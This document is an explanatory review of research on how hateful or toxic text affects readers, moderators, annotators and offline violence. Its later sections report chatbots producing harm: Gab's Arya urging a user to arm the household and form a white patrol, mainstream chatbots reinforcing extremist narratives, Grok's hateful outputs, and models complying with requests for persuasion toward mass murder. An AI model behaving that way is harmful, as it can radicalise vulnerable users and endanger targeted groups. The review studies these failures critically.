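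Most of the 13 studies were surveys that questioned people once, and none recruited clinical patients, so they can't show whether hate speech causes mental illness. The few experiments mostly measured immediate reactions. In one, lesbian, gay and bisexual participants felt their identity was threatened after reading homophobic comments. Replies that opposed the hate reduced this feeling, but mainly when the comments were mild.

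One experiment on hate against transgender people excluded the 16 transgender participants because its designers thought it unethical to show them hate speech about their own group. The decision is understandable, but researchers know little about targeted readers partly because they are most reluctant to expose the people most likely to be hurt.

### Which comes first

A correlation between seeing hate and feeling distressed doesn't show which came first, since unhappy people may see or notice more hate. A third factor can also cause both. For example, a teenager who faces racism at school may be miserable because of it and also follow discussions of racism online, where hateful comments are common.

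According to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary, *Online Racial Discrimination and Suicidal Thoughts Among Black Adolescents*, a study found no direct link between online racism and suicidal thoughts in this group. It did find an indirect link, in which racism was associated with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and those symptoms with suicidal thoughts. The researchers measured everything at the same time, so they couldn't tell what came first or whether one caused another.

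Daily diaries let researchers compare each person's bad days with the same person's other days, so lasting differences between people, such as personality or family income, can't explain the result. In *Adolescents' Daily Race-Related Online Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes* (Tynes, McGee and English, 2025), 141 Black adolescents answered short surveys every day for a week in December 2020. They reported an average of 3.2 experiences of online racism a day, including insults, videos of violence against Black people and biased search results.

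In simplified form, the analysis estimated two equations together:

$$\text{symptoms today} = a_1 + b_1(\text{symptoms yesterday}) + c_1(\text{racism yesterday})$$

$$\text{racism today} = a_2 + b_2(\text{racism yesterday}) + c_2(\text{symptoms yesterday})$$

The first equation shows whether racism predicts worse symptoms than expected from how the person felt the day before. The second allows for the opposite possibility, that people who feel low go on to report more racism.

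The estimate of $c_1$ for online racial discrimination was 0.30 for depressive symptoms (interval 0.16 to 0.48) and 0.19 for anxiety (interval 0.01 to 0.38). These are regression coefficients, so they can't be compared with a *d*. Videos of racial violence also predicted worse symptoms the next day, with smaller coefficients. Positive experiences, such as seeing a kind comment about one's ethnic group, had no clear effect.

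A larger diary study found a similar pattern. Juan Del Toro and Ming-Te Wang had 602 Black and White adolescents complete daily surveys during two-week periods in March, April, May and October 2020 (Psychiatric News, 2022). According to Tynes and colleagues, the adolescents had worse mental health on days when somebody was rude about their ethnic group online and on the day after.

These studies make it likely that online racism worsens adolescents' mood for at least a day. Diaries can't rule out other causes that vary from day to day, such as an upsetting news story that leads to both racist comments and anxiety. 2020 was also an unusual year. Tynes and colleagues found no clear correlation between how much discrimination adolescents experienced over the whole week and how depressed they were on average. This could mean the effect on mood soon fades, but a week is too short to tell.

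The year-long study by Gibson and colleagues leaves the order of events uncertain. It relates the change in exposure over the year to depression at the end, so an adolescent could have become depressed first and started noticing more racism afterwards. Its participants also came from the same national survey as those in the diary study by Tynes and colleagues, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

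In the diary study, Tynes and colleagues also asked teenagers about biased algorithms, for instance whether a search had produced biased results or a photo filter had made them look more European. These experiences predicted slightly more anxiety and depressive symptoms the next day, though both intervals barely excluded zero. This suggests that a biased machine can bother people even when no human is insulting them. Women's ratings of the stereotyped errors in image search suggest the same. The diary findings don't concern chatbots, which hardly any teenagers used in 2020.

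### People who moderate content

If reading toxic text can cause lasting harm, that harm should be easiest to see in people who read it all day. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed moderators at an international company that works for the entertainment industry, and 160 of about 200 responded. The high response rate matters because an earlier survey by the same team recruited anonymous volunteers online and may have attracted those who were suffering most.

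The main measure was a questionnaire with ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma and daily functioning over the past week.

| Share of moderators with | Earlier online survey | Survey of one company |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe psychological distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| A score associated with clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.75% |
| Low well-being | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Rates of distress were lower in the second survey, which suggests that distressed people were more likely to take part in the first, though the moderators at the company were also younger and had spent less time in the job. Either way, it is a serious problem when a third of a workforce has symptoms typical of depression.

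Neither survey shows how much of this is due to the content, because neither had a comparison group of people with similar jobs and pay who read nothing disturbing. Moderators can be unhappy because of night shifts, strict targets or low wages, and call-centre workers have some of the same complaints. Of the 160 moderators, 89 had previously worked in customer support, and half of those said that moving to moderation had improved their well-being.

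Spence and DeMarco also found that moderators who saw distressing content every day scored 4.7 points higher on distress than those who saw it less than once a month, a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations. The daily group had more symptoms of secondary trauma too, which people can develop from exposure to other people's suffering.

Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, meaning that more exposure goes with more harm, but their figures look more like a single step. Moderators who saw distressing content weekly or monthly were almost exactly as distressed as those who saw it less often, and only those who saw it daily were clearly more distressed. The question is also circular, because it asked how often people saw content that *they* found distressing. Someone who is already anxious or depressed will find more of the same material distressing, and will therefore seem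 to have had more exposure.

Even a perfect measure of exposure would not show which material the moderators were reacting to. More than three quarters had seen hate speech, but about a third had also seen material showing the sexual abuse of children. Spence and DeMarco did not estimate the effect of hateful text on its own.

### Following moderators over time

Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators engaged in resilience*, followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, while it offered them training in coping with stress. Average scores for secondary traumatic stress hardly changed. On a scale from 10 to 50, they were 21.1 in the first three months of employment, 21.5 at five to ten months and 21.2 at 11 to 16 months. Burnout increased slightly.

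Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed the third survey, and they had been doing better than the rest from the start. Their average stress score at the first survey was 20.2, which implies about 21.8 for the other 180. Among the 131, stress rose from 20.2 to 21.2 and burnout from 16.9 to 18.0. These changes are small, between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, and the increase in stress could be due to chance, but comparing the full groups at each survey makes the trend look flatter than it was.

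Some of the missing moderators may have quit because the work was making them ill, while others had joined too late for a third survey or chose not to answer, and Savio and colleagues couldn't tell these groups apart. The first survey also came after people had worked for an average of two months, so it can't detect harm done in the first weeks.

TaskUs employs all the researchers on this study and has an interest in showing that its moderators are safe. It also screens applicants for psychological traits that might put them at risk. The study had no control group, so it can't show that the training works. At most, it suggests that people who are chosen for resilience, get paid time for their well-being, and stay in the job don't usually deteriorate quickly.

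Some moderators become seriously ill. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe a moderator with PTSD, and Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court's ruling that work caused a moderator's mental illness. These cases make it hard to argue that the job is harmless, but they don't show how common such illness is.

### People who label text for AI companies

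Developers also pay people to read toxic text so that models will produce less of it. In the best-known case, Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing firm Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for toxic text. The workers took home less than two dollars an hour. All four workers Time interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading a graphic passage.

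Sama ended the contract in February 2022, months earlier than planned. In July 2023, former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their working conditions.

This case is more relevant to text than most research on moderators, because the workers were mainly reading. But much of what they read described child abuse and torture, which is far worse than the insults and stereotypes that most toxicity tests count. Interviews with four people also can't be used to estimate a rate of illness. Comparable figures are hard to find for other data annotators, or for red-teamers, who deliberately provoke a model to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers may be in an unusual position, because they have to invent hateful requests as well as read the answers.

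### Softening the text

One way to protect these workers would be to make the text less unpleasant before they read it. In earlier experiments, blurring disturbing images or turning them grey made moderators feel better without reducing their accuracy. Text is harder to soften because most of its harm comes from its meaning.

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that alters hateful comments before moderators read them. It covers the name of the group under attack with a grey box and uses a language model to replace offensive phrases with milder ones. Moderators can click to see the original words. In the study, 80 people acted as moderators on a fictional news site and judged real hateful comments. One group saw the comments unchanged, one saw them with the targets hidden, one saw milder wording, and one used the complete tool.

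Participants who saw modified comments rated the hate as less severe. Accuracy was similar in every group, between 75 and 80 percent, and participants who saw milder wording caught slightly more of the hateful comments.

But participants' negative emotions and fatigue after the task were about the same with and without the tool. In interviews, they still said it gave them time to prepare for the original text and helped keep them from accepting the prejudiced opinions as normal.

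The experiment was too small to be conclusive. If each of the four groups had about 20 people, a comparison between two of them had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if *d* was about 0.9 or more. It would probably have missed an improvement of 0.3, which would still be worthwhile. Participants also did the task only once, whereas moderators do it for months, so the experiment couldn't test whether softer wording prevents a gradual decline.

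It is also possible that the tool really doesn't help much. A polite sentence claiming that some group is subhuman expresses the same idea as one with slurs, and readers can often guess what is under the grey box. If so, removing slurs from a model's output will lower its toxicity score more than it reduces readers' distress.

### From a moderator's shift to one chatbot reply

Moderators encounter far more toxic text than chatbot users do. Spence and DeMarco write that moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds to make a decision. At 30 seconds each, an eight-hour shift covers 960 items. If we assume that one in ten is hateful, a moderator sees about 24,000 hateful items in a 250-day working year.

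Suppose a chatbot user has five conversations a day. If one conversation in 10,000 contains unsolicited toxic text, as in the earlier illustration, this user will encounter it about once every five and a half years. At one in 100, the user would encounter it about 18 times a year, which is still less than a moderator in this example sees early in a single shift.

Dividing a moderator's symptoms by 24,000 to estimate the harm of one reply would be a mistake, because it assumes that every item does the same small amount of damage and that the damage adds up. The survey by Spence and DeMarco gives some reason to doubt this. It linked only daily exposure to more distress, so a single reply may do less harm than the calculation suggests. It may also do more, because moderators expect hate, are paid to read it and are often not its targets, while a user who asks for help with a job application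 and gets a racist remark has had no warning.

The tweet experiment is better evidence about the effect of a single bad reply than any study of moderators. It suggests that a targeted reader may be quite upset at the time. The diary studies suggest that the distress could last into the next day, although they measured abuse from people, which may hurt more than abuse from a machine. There is no good evidence that one hateful reply causes depression or PTSD in an otherwise healthy reader. A reply that personally attacks someone who is already suicidal could be much more dangerous, and averages from healthy volunteers can't rule that out.

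The research on moderators applies more directly to people with similar exposure, such as annotators, red-teamers, and perhaps users who get abusive messages from a chatbot companion every day.

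## Whether exposure leads to hateful speech, discrimination or violence

If hateful text makes readers insult people, turn them away or attack them, the harm goes well beyond the readers' own distress. The evidence gets weaker as the conduct gets more serious. A good field experiment suggests that when people see more toxic posts, they write slightly more of them. Research on discrimination relies mostly on small laboratory studies with imaginary stakes. The best evidence on violence concerns radio and social media that reached whole regions at once. None of these studies used text written by AI.

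### Toxic posts and what readers write

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested whether toxic posts make readers write toxic posts themselves, in a preregistered experiment with 742 people. Participants, recruited in July 2022 mostly through Twitter adverts, installed a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded what they saw and did. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 of them, chosen at random. It counted a text as toxic if the classifier Detoxify scored it above 0.3.

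The recruitment adverts didn't mention toxicity, and on Twitter the extension typically hid a toxic post within half a second, so most participants probably didn't notice. The extension hid about 7 percent of the posts and comments they would have seen in their browsers, which cut the average toxicity score of what they saw by 73 percent. It never hid anything they wrote themselves.

| Platform | Average toxicity score of participants' own posts | Change from hiding toxic posts | Change in time spent per day |
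|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.037 | −0.011 (30% lower) | −1.3 minutes (9% lower) |
| Twitter | 0.075 | −0.019 (25% lower) | −0.4 minutes (not significant) |
| YouTube | 0.081 | −0.037 (not significant) | −0.6 minutes (7% lower) |

The percentages make the effect on people's own writing look larger than it is. They are falls in the average score across posts that were mostly harmless to begin with, so they don't mean that a quarter of toxic tweets disappeared. The falls on Facebook and Twitter were each 0.13 standard deviations, which is small. The standard error for Twitter implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 40 percent for the fall there, and the Facebook result is close to the threshold for statistical significance.

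Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found no significant effect on YouTube. Participants rarely commented there, so the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a large fall from a small rise. The researchers suggest they found no significant effect because people go to YouTube to watch videos, but the estimated fall was larger there than on the other two platforms.

It's less clear why people's posts became less toxic. They may have picked up the tone of the posts around them, or they may have seen fewer insulting tweets that they would have answered with insults. In the second case, their toxicity scores would fall without any change in the people themselves, and their posts would presumably become more toxic again once the insults reappeared.

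The survey at the end of the experiment gives a little support to the second explanation. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked participants to rate the toxicity of seven posts, to find out whether six weeks of politer feeds had changed what seemed normal to them. If people had been desensitised and were now recovering, the group with hidden posts should have given higher ratings. The ratings did not differ significantly, but the researchers could match only 384 participants to their survey answers, and they warn against treating this null result as definitive.

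Some of the toxicity may also have moved to other sites. Participants who had toxic posts hidden from them spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. The extension measured their time on those sites but not what they wrote there. The effects on engagement and on participants' own toxicity were stronger among those who had seen more toxic material than the median participant before the experiment.

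In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, participants who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments. They gained nothing by doing so, which suggests they were curious. A person who opens a hostile comment section has more chances to join in.

These results apply to toxic text in general more than to hate speech. Detoxify reacts strongly to swearing, and the experiment didn't test whether hiding racist posts makes people write fewer racist ones. Amalia Álvarez-Benjumea and Fabian Winter came closer to testing that in an earlier laboratory study, *Normative Change and Culture of Hate* (2018). They had people comment in an online forum, and participants were less likely to write hateful comments if the researchers had deleted earlier hateful ones. Leaving the hateful comments up and adding objections to them had no clear effect. Participants seem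 to have followed others' example, which fits the idea that readers infer social norms from hateful text.

The findings probably apply fairly well to AI text posted in public, since a reader who sees an insult in a comment section usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. In a private chat, however, a user who is rude back to a chatbot hurts nobody. Other people could be harmed only if the user then wrote something elsewhere.

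### Changing what hateful users post

If hateful posting depends on what people see, friendlier messages should reduce it. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), Jahani, Kolic and colleagues tested this on X in Nigeria with 73,136 users who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate at least twice. They randomly chose which groups of users could be shown adverts during a 20-week campaign. The adverts contained a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities promoted tolerance.

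Hateful posts and reposts fell by 2.5 percent in the group eligible for the adverts. X delivered the adverts to only 45.8 percent of that group, so the effect on those who received them was larger. If the campaign affected nobody else,

$$\frac{2.5\%}{0.458}\approx 5.5\%.$$

About three quarters of the reduction was still there over the four months after the campaign.

The adverts may have made people use X less without making them any kinder. Total posting fell by 4.6 percent, more than hateful posting did, though the difference could be due to chance. The effect was concentrated in users who had previously posted relatively little hate. Jahani and colleagues found no significant change among those who had posted the most, similar to the null result for chatbots that tried to reform toxic Reddit users.

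The Nigerian experiment tested messages of tolerance, and hateful messages may not have an equal and opposite effect. But its campaign, with more than 900,000 advert views, changed hateful posting by a few percent, so a single hateful reply from a chatbot is unlikely to change an ordinary user's posting much.

### Discrimination

Experiments on discrimination need to give readers something to withhold, such as money or a job. Fabio Fasoli, Anne Maass and Andrea Carnaghi (2015) asked heterosexual participants to divide an imaginary budget between two health programmes. Participants gave less to HIV prevention, which they associated with gay men, after exposure to a homophobic slur than after exposure to a neutral word for the same group. A single word therefore seems able to affect a decision, but the money wasn't real and participants decided straight after seeing the word.

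Some effects appear only in people who were already prejudiced. In one experiment, which other researchers have since tried to repeat, reading sexist jokes made men less willing to donate to a women's organisation only if they already had hostile attitudes to women. The anti-Muslim Facebook comments had a similar pattern of effects.

Before the 2016 US election, Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin offered people the chance to authorise a donation of real money to an anti-immigration organisation (*From Extreme to Mainstream*, 2020). People were less willing to do so if they thought others might find out. Telling them that Donald Trump was very likely to win their state removed this reluctance, but it didn't change how many were willing to donate in private. The experiment is only indirect evidence, because the participants didn't read hate speech, but it shows that people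 can start to act on a prejudice in public without becoming more prejudiced.

Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Pauline Grosjean, Federico Masera and Hasin Yousaf analysed 35 million traffic stops by American police around the time of Trump's campaign rallies in 2015 and 2016. After a rally, the probability that a stopped driver was Black rose by nearly 6 percent, for example from 20 to about 21 percent. The increase was larger among officers whose earlier stops suggested racial bias. These results are more informative than those of a budget exercise because they concern real discrimination by people with power over others. But a rally also brings crowds, arguments and news coverage, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the speech itself from the effects of everything around it.

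Clear null results are hard to find, apart from the groups that didn't react in these studies. That is a reason for caution, because publication bias most distorts small experiments with several possible outcomes. The Campbell review of hateful content also reports some links between exposure and behaviour, but these are mostly correlations. No experiment seems to have shown employers hateful text and then measured whom they hired. The closest test with AI, the hiring experiment with Jennifer and John, used only polite adjectives.

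A chatbot's biased advice may lead to discrimination more directly than its hateful text does, because people can follow the advice without becoming more prejudiced.

### Why experiments can't measure violence

Violence is too rare to study by showing people hateful text and waiting. Suppose one person in a million commits a hate-motivated attack each year, and that regular exposure to hateful text doubles the risk. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this within a year, researchers would need about

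$$n=\frac{2.8^2\,(0.000001+0.000002)}{(0.000001)^2}\approx 23.5\text{ million people}$$

in each group.

Researchers have instead looked for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to local hatred, such as a technical fault or the terrain, exposes some places to more hateful material than others. This lets them study whole countries and count real attacks. The weak point is always the assumption that the places would otherwise have had similar amounts of violence.

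### Social media and hate crime

The best-known example is *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), by the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz. They studied attacks on refugees in Germany after the large arrivals of 2015. As a weekly measure of anti-refugee feeling online, they counted posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). They then examined whether attacks rose more in towns with heavy Facebook use during weeks with many such posts. In simplified form, the model is

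$$\text{attacks}_{it}=a_i+w_t+\beta\,(\text{Facebook use}_i\times\text{posts}_t)+\text{error}_{it}.$$

The term $a_i$ accounts for lasting differences between towns, such as poverty or a strong far-right scene, and $w_t$ accounts for events that affect the whole country in a given week. After these adjustments, $\beta$ measures the extra attacks in towns with heavy Facebook use when anti-refugee posts surge. Müller and Schwarz found that $\beta$ was positive.

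People in those towns might also react more strongly to news about refugees for reasons unrelated to Facebook. Müller and Schwarz tested this using internet and Facebook outages. If those other reasons alone explained the attacks, an outage should make no difference. In an early version of the paper, they reported that outages fully removed the link between social media and attacks.

*The New York Times* reported in 2018 that attacks on refugees were about 50 percent more common where Facebook use was one standard deviation above average. That figure is a poor measure of the effect of reading hateful posts, because it compares places by their overall Facebook use, most of which has nothing to do with refugees.

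Critics also objected to how Müller and Schwarz measured Facebook use. Facebook doesn't publish the number of users in each town, so they estimated general activity from the number of local followers of the page for Nutella, the chocolate spread. The page was popular and not political, but its followers may still differ from other users. Müller and Schwarz responded by showing similar results with other measures, including followers of the AfD's own page. This partly addresses the objection, though people who follow the AfD aren't representative of Facebook users either.

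*From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023), a later study by Müller and Schwarz, examined Twitter use and anti-Muslim hate crime in the United States. Twitter became popular at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007, and counties where more people joined around the time of the festival still had more users years later. Müller and Schwarz used this accident of history to predict each county's Twitter use. After Trump began his presidential campaign, the increase in anti-Muslim hate crime was more than 30 percent larger in counties where Twitter use was one standard deviation higher.

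Counties with early Twitter users may differ from others, perhaps because their residents are younger or better educated. Müller and Schwarz compared them with counties whose residents followed the festival's account but had joined Twitter before the festival, which should remove much of this difference. However, American police forces report hate crimes unevenly. If places with more Twitter users also became better at recording attacks, the estimate would be too high.

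Social media seems to do the most damage where hostility already exists. Bursztyn and colleagues studied the Russian network VK, whose early spread depended partly on where its founder's fellow students came from. More VK use led to more ethnic hate crime, but only in cities where nationalist parties had been strong before VK existed.

### A law against hateful posts

If hateful posts cause attacks, removing them should reduce attacks. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) came fully into force in January 2018 and required large platforms to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Companies faced fines of up to 50 million euros for systematic failures.

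*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez-Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) compared places with more and fewer far-right Facebook users before and after the law. Online posts about refugees became less inflammatory, and anti-refugee hate crimes fell by about 1 percent more for each standard deviation increase in far-right Facebook use.

That effect is small, and the estimate relies on attacks otherwise following the same trend everywhere. Attacks on refugees in Germany had already fallen sharply from their peak, and places with many attacks had further to fall. The researchers can check whether trends were similar before the law, but they can't observe what would have happened without it.

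Even if NetzDG prevented attacks, it may have done so in ways other than changing what readers saw. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out that most moderation combines removing posts with penalizing the people who wrote them. Fewer posts could also make it harder for attackers to find each other. A chatbot's toxicity filter neither penalizes people for their posts nor makes it harder for attackers to meet, so the law is weak evidence about what such a filter would prevent.

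### Radio in Rwanda

The most extreme case is the 1994 genocide of Rwanda's Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) broadcast propaganda against the Tutsi and encouraged listeners to kill them. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott used differences in radio reception caused by Rwanda's hills to estimate the effect of the broadcasts. FM signals travel roughly in straight lines, so a hill can block reception in one village while a similar village nearby receives the broadcasts clearly.

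Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that had different radio reception but were similar in features such as altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted for taking part. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 percent of the violence, to RTLM. Much of the effect on militia violence came through neighbouring villages. Where more people nearby could hear RTLM, more people joined the militias, even if their own village had poor reception.

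The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier argued that people overestimate the role of hate radio. Many areas had poor reception, and the convicted perpetrators he interviewed more often said that local leaders and neighbours had recruited them face to face. People who could receive the broadcasts also did not necessarily listen to them. But these objections weigh more against the popular idea that radio drove the genocide than against a figure of 10 percent. At 10 percent, most perpetrators could have had other reasons, and the effect on neighbouring villages suggests that some of the radio's influence spread through the same face-to-face contacts.

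RTLM's broadcasts went far beyond toxic text as AI tests define it. The station told people to kill while the authorities and armed militias were organising the killing. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate does not imply that hateful words cause a tenth of the violence in a peaceful country.

### Media and radicalisation

Research on radicalisation, the process by which people come to support or take part in extremist violence, covers more ordinary exposure. Michael Wolfowicz, Badi Hasisi and David Weisburd reviewed this research for the Campbell series in 2022 (*What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*). They found only 4 experiments and 49 observational studies, mostly of low quality.

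In the experiments, exposure to media increased radical attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations on average, but the confidence interval included zero. The effect was slightly larger among people with aggressive personalities. The experiments measured attitudes, so they provide no evidence about violent acts.

The observational studies found stronger links than the experiments did. Exposure to radical content online correlated with radical attitudes and behaviour at roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so it accounted for between 4 and 9 percent of the differences between people. But people who sympathise with extremists look for extremist content, which may explain much of the gap between the two kinds of study.

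### How a private chat differs

If much of the violence in the natural experiments came from people coordinating with each other, a chatbot's insults should cause far less violence. People who heard RTLM knew that many neighbours had heard it too and that some might act on it, and leaders were there to tell them what to do. Facebook also lets users see how many others agree with a hateful post and find people to join them in an attack. Reading hate in a private chat doesn't show a user what the neighbours think or put the user in touch with accomplices.

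On the other hand, there is nobody else in a private chat to object. In GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026), Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation says such conversations have fewer checks and balances than other platforms. A chatbot can also spend hours responding to one person's grievance and agreeing with it. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) cites earlier work by their organisation, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which suggests that one-to-one contact matters more for radicalisation than broad exposure to violent extremist content. If this is right, studies of radio and Facebook could underestimate the danger of a chatbot to a few vulnerable people and overestimate its effect on everyone else.

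AI text can also spread beyond private chats. Someone could use a model to run hundreds of accounts that spread the same false story about a local minority during a riot, which would be much closer to the German and Rwandan cases. A change to a popular chatbot could also send the same hateful message to many users at once, as happened publicly with Grok in July 2025. Even then, the risk would be greatest where there is already a conflict and people are ready to organise violence.

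### What chatbots reply to people with extremist views

Dukić and colleagues sent ten chatbots prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. The prompts simulated three stages: first contact with extremist ideas, the strengthening of existing beliefs, and possible action. The researchers classified about 1,800 replies by how much risk they posed.

The choice of chatbot mattered more than the wording of the prompts. Arya, a chatbot from the fringe company Gab.ai, gave high-risk replies 162 times out of 180. In one conversation about crime by migrants, it advised the user to "Arm your household now" and form a patrol of white men, according to *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*. Among replies from mainstream chatbots, one in 30 was high risk, and more than half clearly challenged or redirected the user. Only Anthropic's Claude consistently calmed conversations down.

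Dukić and colleagues found that chatbots tended to keep whatever stance they had adopted, so the bad replies (one in 30) probably cluster in certain conversations. If they were spread evenly, a conversation of ten exchanges would have a 29 percent chance of containing at least one. Clustering means that fewer conversations contain bad replies, but those that do may be worse. On a risk scale from 1 to 5, the average score for mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the start of conversations to 2.1 at the end.

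Most of the high-risk replies reinforced a harmful story, especially a conspiracy theory, rather than directly calling for violence. A toxicity classifier could easily miss them. For example, "You're right, they are hiding the truth from you" contains no insult, but it could matter more to someone planning an attack than a slur would.

### The Elevate benchmark

In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call Foundation about Elevate, a newer test of 11 chatbots. The foundation supports commitments that governments and technology companies made after a gunman killed 51 Muslim worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 and livestreamed the attack.

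Elevate has two kinds of scenario. In the first, a simulated user looks for information about extremism, and the chatbot should recognise when to refuse or leave something out. In the second, the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot should respond without making it more ideological. The most basic requirement is that the chatbot must not endorse or introduce extremist justifications.

According to Windeler and Rice in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, the developers built these conversations by writing opening messages based on research into what extremists say online, then using AI to simulate the user over several exchanges. A panel that included people who help others leave violent movements checked whether the scenarios were realistic. Judges scored each conversation against a rubric, and the developers planned to compare AI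 judges with human ones, using the experts' verdicts as the standard.

A chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges fail it. Rice told Jankowicz that the team didn't require the judges to be unanimous because people disagree about where harm begins. That seems sensible, but it means a reply that only a slim majority fails counts the same as one that every judge fails. Publishing the split for each conversation would make the scores easier to interpret.

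The test can show which chatbots are more likely to reinforce a user's grievance and whether a new version has improved, but not how many people a chatbot makes violent. The simulated user lacks a real person's circumstances, such as friends, a job or a gun, and another model generates its messages by predicting what an angry person would write. A real person might find the chatbot's agreement thrilling, or get bored and stop. To estimate the effect on violence, researchers would also need to know how many people have such conversations and how much a bad reply raises the risk that one of them will attack someone, and nobody has a good estimate of that increase in risk.

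Real attacks don't provide evidence that reading hateful text leads to violence either. Rice mentioned the shootings in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and at Florida State University as harms that can follow when nobody discusses where a chatbot's limits should be. But Windeler and Rice write that the Tumbler Ridge attacker allegedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack, and that OpenAI did not alert local police although its safety team had recommended it. This is a serious failure, but a different one from hateful text making a reader violent.

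Tech Against Terrorism (2026) counts more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI acted as an "operational assistant" in terrorism or mass violence. Over a billion people use chatbots, so some attackers would have used one even if it made no difference to them. Investigators would need to establish in each case whether the AI gave the attacker an idea, a plan or a motive, and a toxicity score is relevant only to the motive.

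Other tests measure what a model will write on request. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests to persuade someone of extreme positions, including support for mass murder, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so on plainly harmful topics. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Such text could help an extremist recruiter, who would still have to get it to readers and convince them.

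A more informative study could randomly assign volunteers to discuss a mild grievance with a chatbot that either agrees with everything or gently disagrees, then give them real money to share with a member of the group they blame. This would measure actual behavior, though only discrimination and not violence.

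## Which findings held up when repeated

Many of the effects described so far come from a single experiment, often a small one. Attempts to repeat similar findings give some idea of how reliable such results are. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from 54 journals, usually with more than enough data to detect an effect of the original size. In 55 percent of cases, researchers again found a significant effect in the same direction. The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10, which for an experiment with two equal groups is equivalent to *d* falling from about 0.52 to 0.20. Someone who knows only that one paper reported a medium effect should therefore expect a small one.

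Large preregistered replications did not find that sexist jokes bring out men's hostility to women, or that people perform worse when something reminds them of a stereotype about their group. People often cite earlier findings of both effects as evidence that demeaning text does more than hurt feelings.

### Sexist jokes

Many of the hateful requests in chatbot logs are for jokes, so it matters whether jokes change how people behave. According to prejudiced norm theory, which the psychologist Thomas Ford and colleagues developed, a joke that disparages a group puts people in a playful frame of mind, in which they don't examine the content critically. It also signals that prejudice is acceptable among the people present. People who already dislike the group then feel free to show it.

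According to the theory, jokes release prejudice that people already hold rather than create it. Later experiments suggested that this happens mainly with groups that society is ambivalent about, such as Muslims or gay men. People already feel free to disparage terrorists and politicians, so a joke about them changes little.

In a 2013 study, Thomae and Viki gave 107 men a questionnaire on hostile sexism (open antagonism towards women) and then five jokes to read. One group read four sexist jokes and a neutral one, and the other read four neutral jokes and a sexist one. The men then imagined themselves in five date-rape scenarios and rated how likely they would have been to act as the man did. Among men high in hostile sexism, those who had read four sexist jokes reported greater willingness to commit rape than those who had read one.

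Ten years later, McLatchie and Thomae repeated the experiment in two preregistered studies with 530 men in total, reported in *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men* (2023). The first study used the original jokes, and the second used newer ones in case the old ones had dated. Manuela Thomae was the first author of the original study, so it's hard to blame the result on replicators who misunderstood the method or wanted it to fail.

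Neither replication found the effect. In the first, the link between sexist jokes and hostile sexism was significant but in the opposite direction, because sexist jokes were associated with slightly lower willingness among the more hostile men. The second found no significant link.

McLatchie and Thomae also combined all three experiments and calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. It was 0.04, so the data are about 25 times more probable if sexist jokes have no extra effect on hostile men than if they have the predicted effect.

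The 25 to 1 ratio depends on how large an effect the theory predicts. The calculation allowed for effects more than five times the size of the original one, and the larger the predicted effect, the worse a result near zero fits it. If the theory predicts an effect closer to the one Thomae and Viki found, the results of the two replications alone are roughly seven times more probable if there is no effect. This is still good evidence against the finding, but weaker than 25 to 1.

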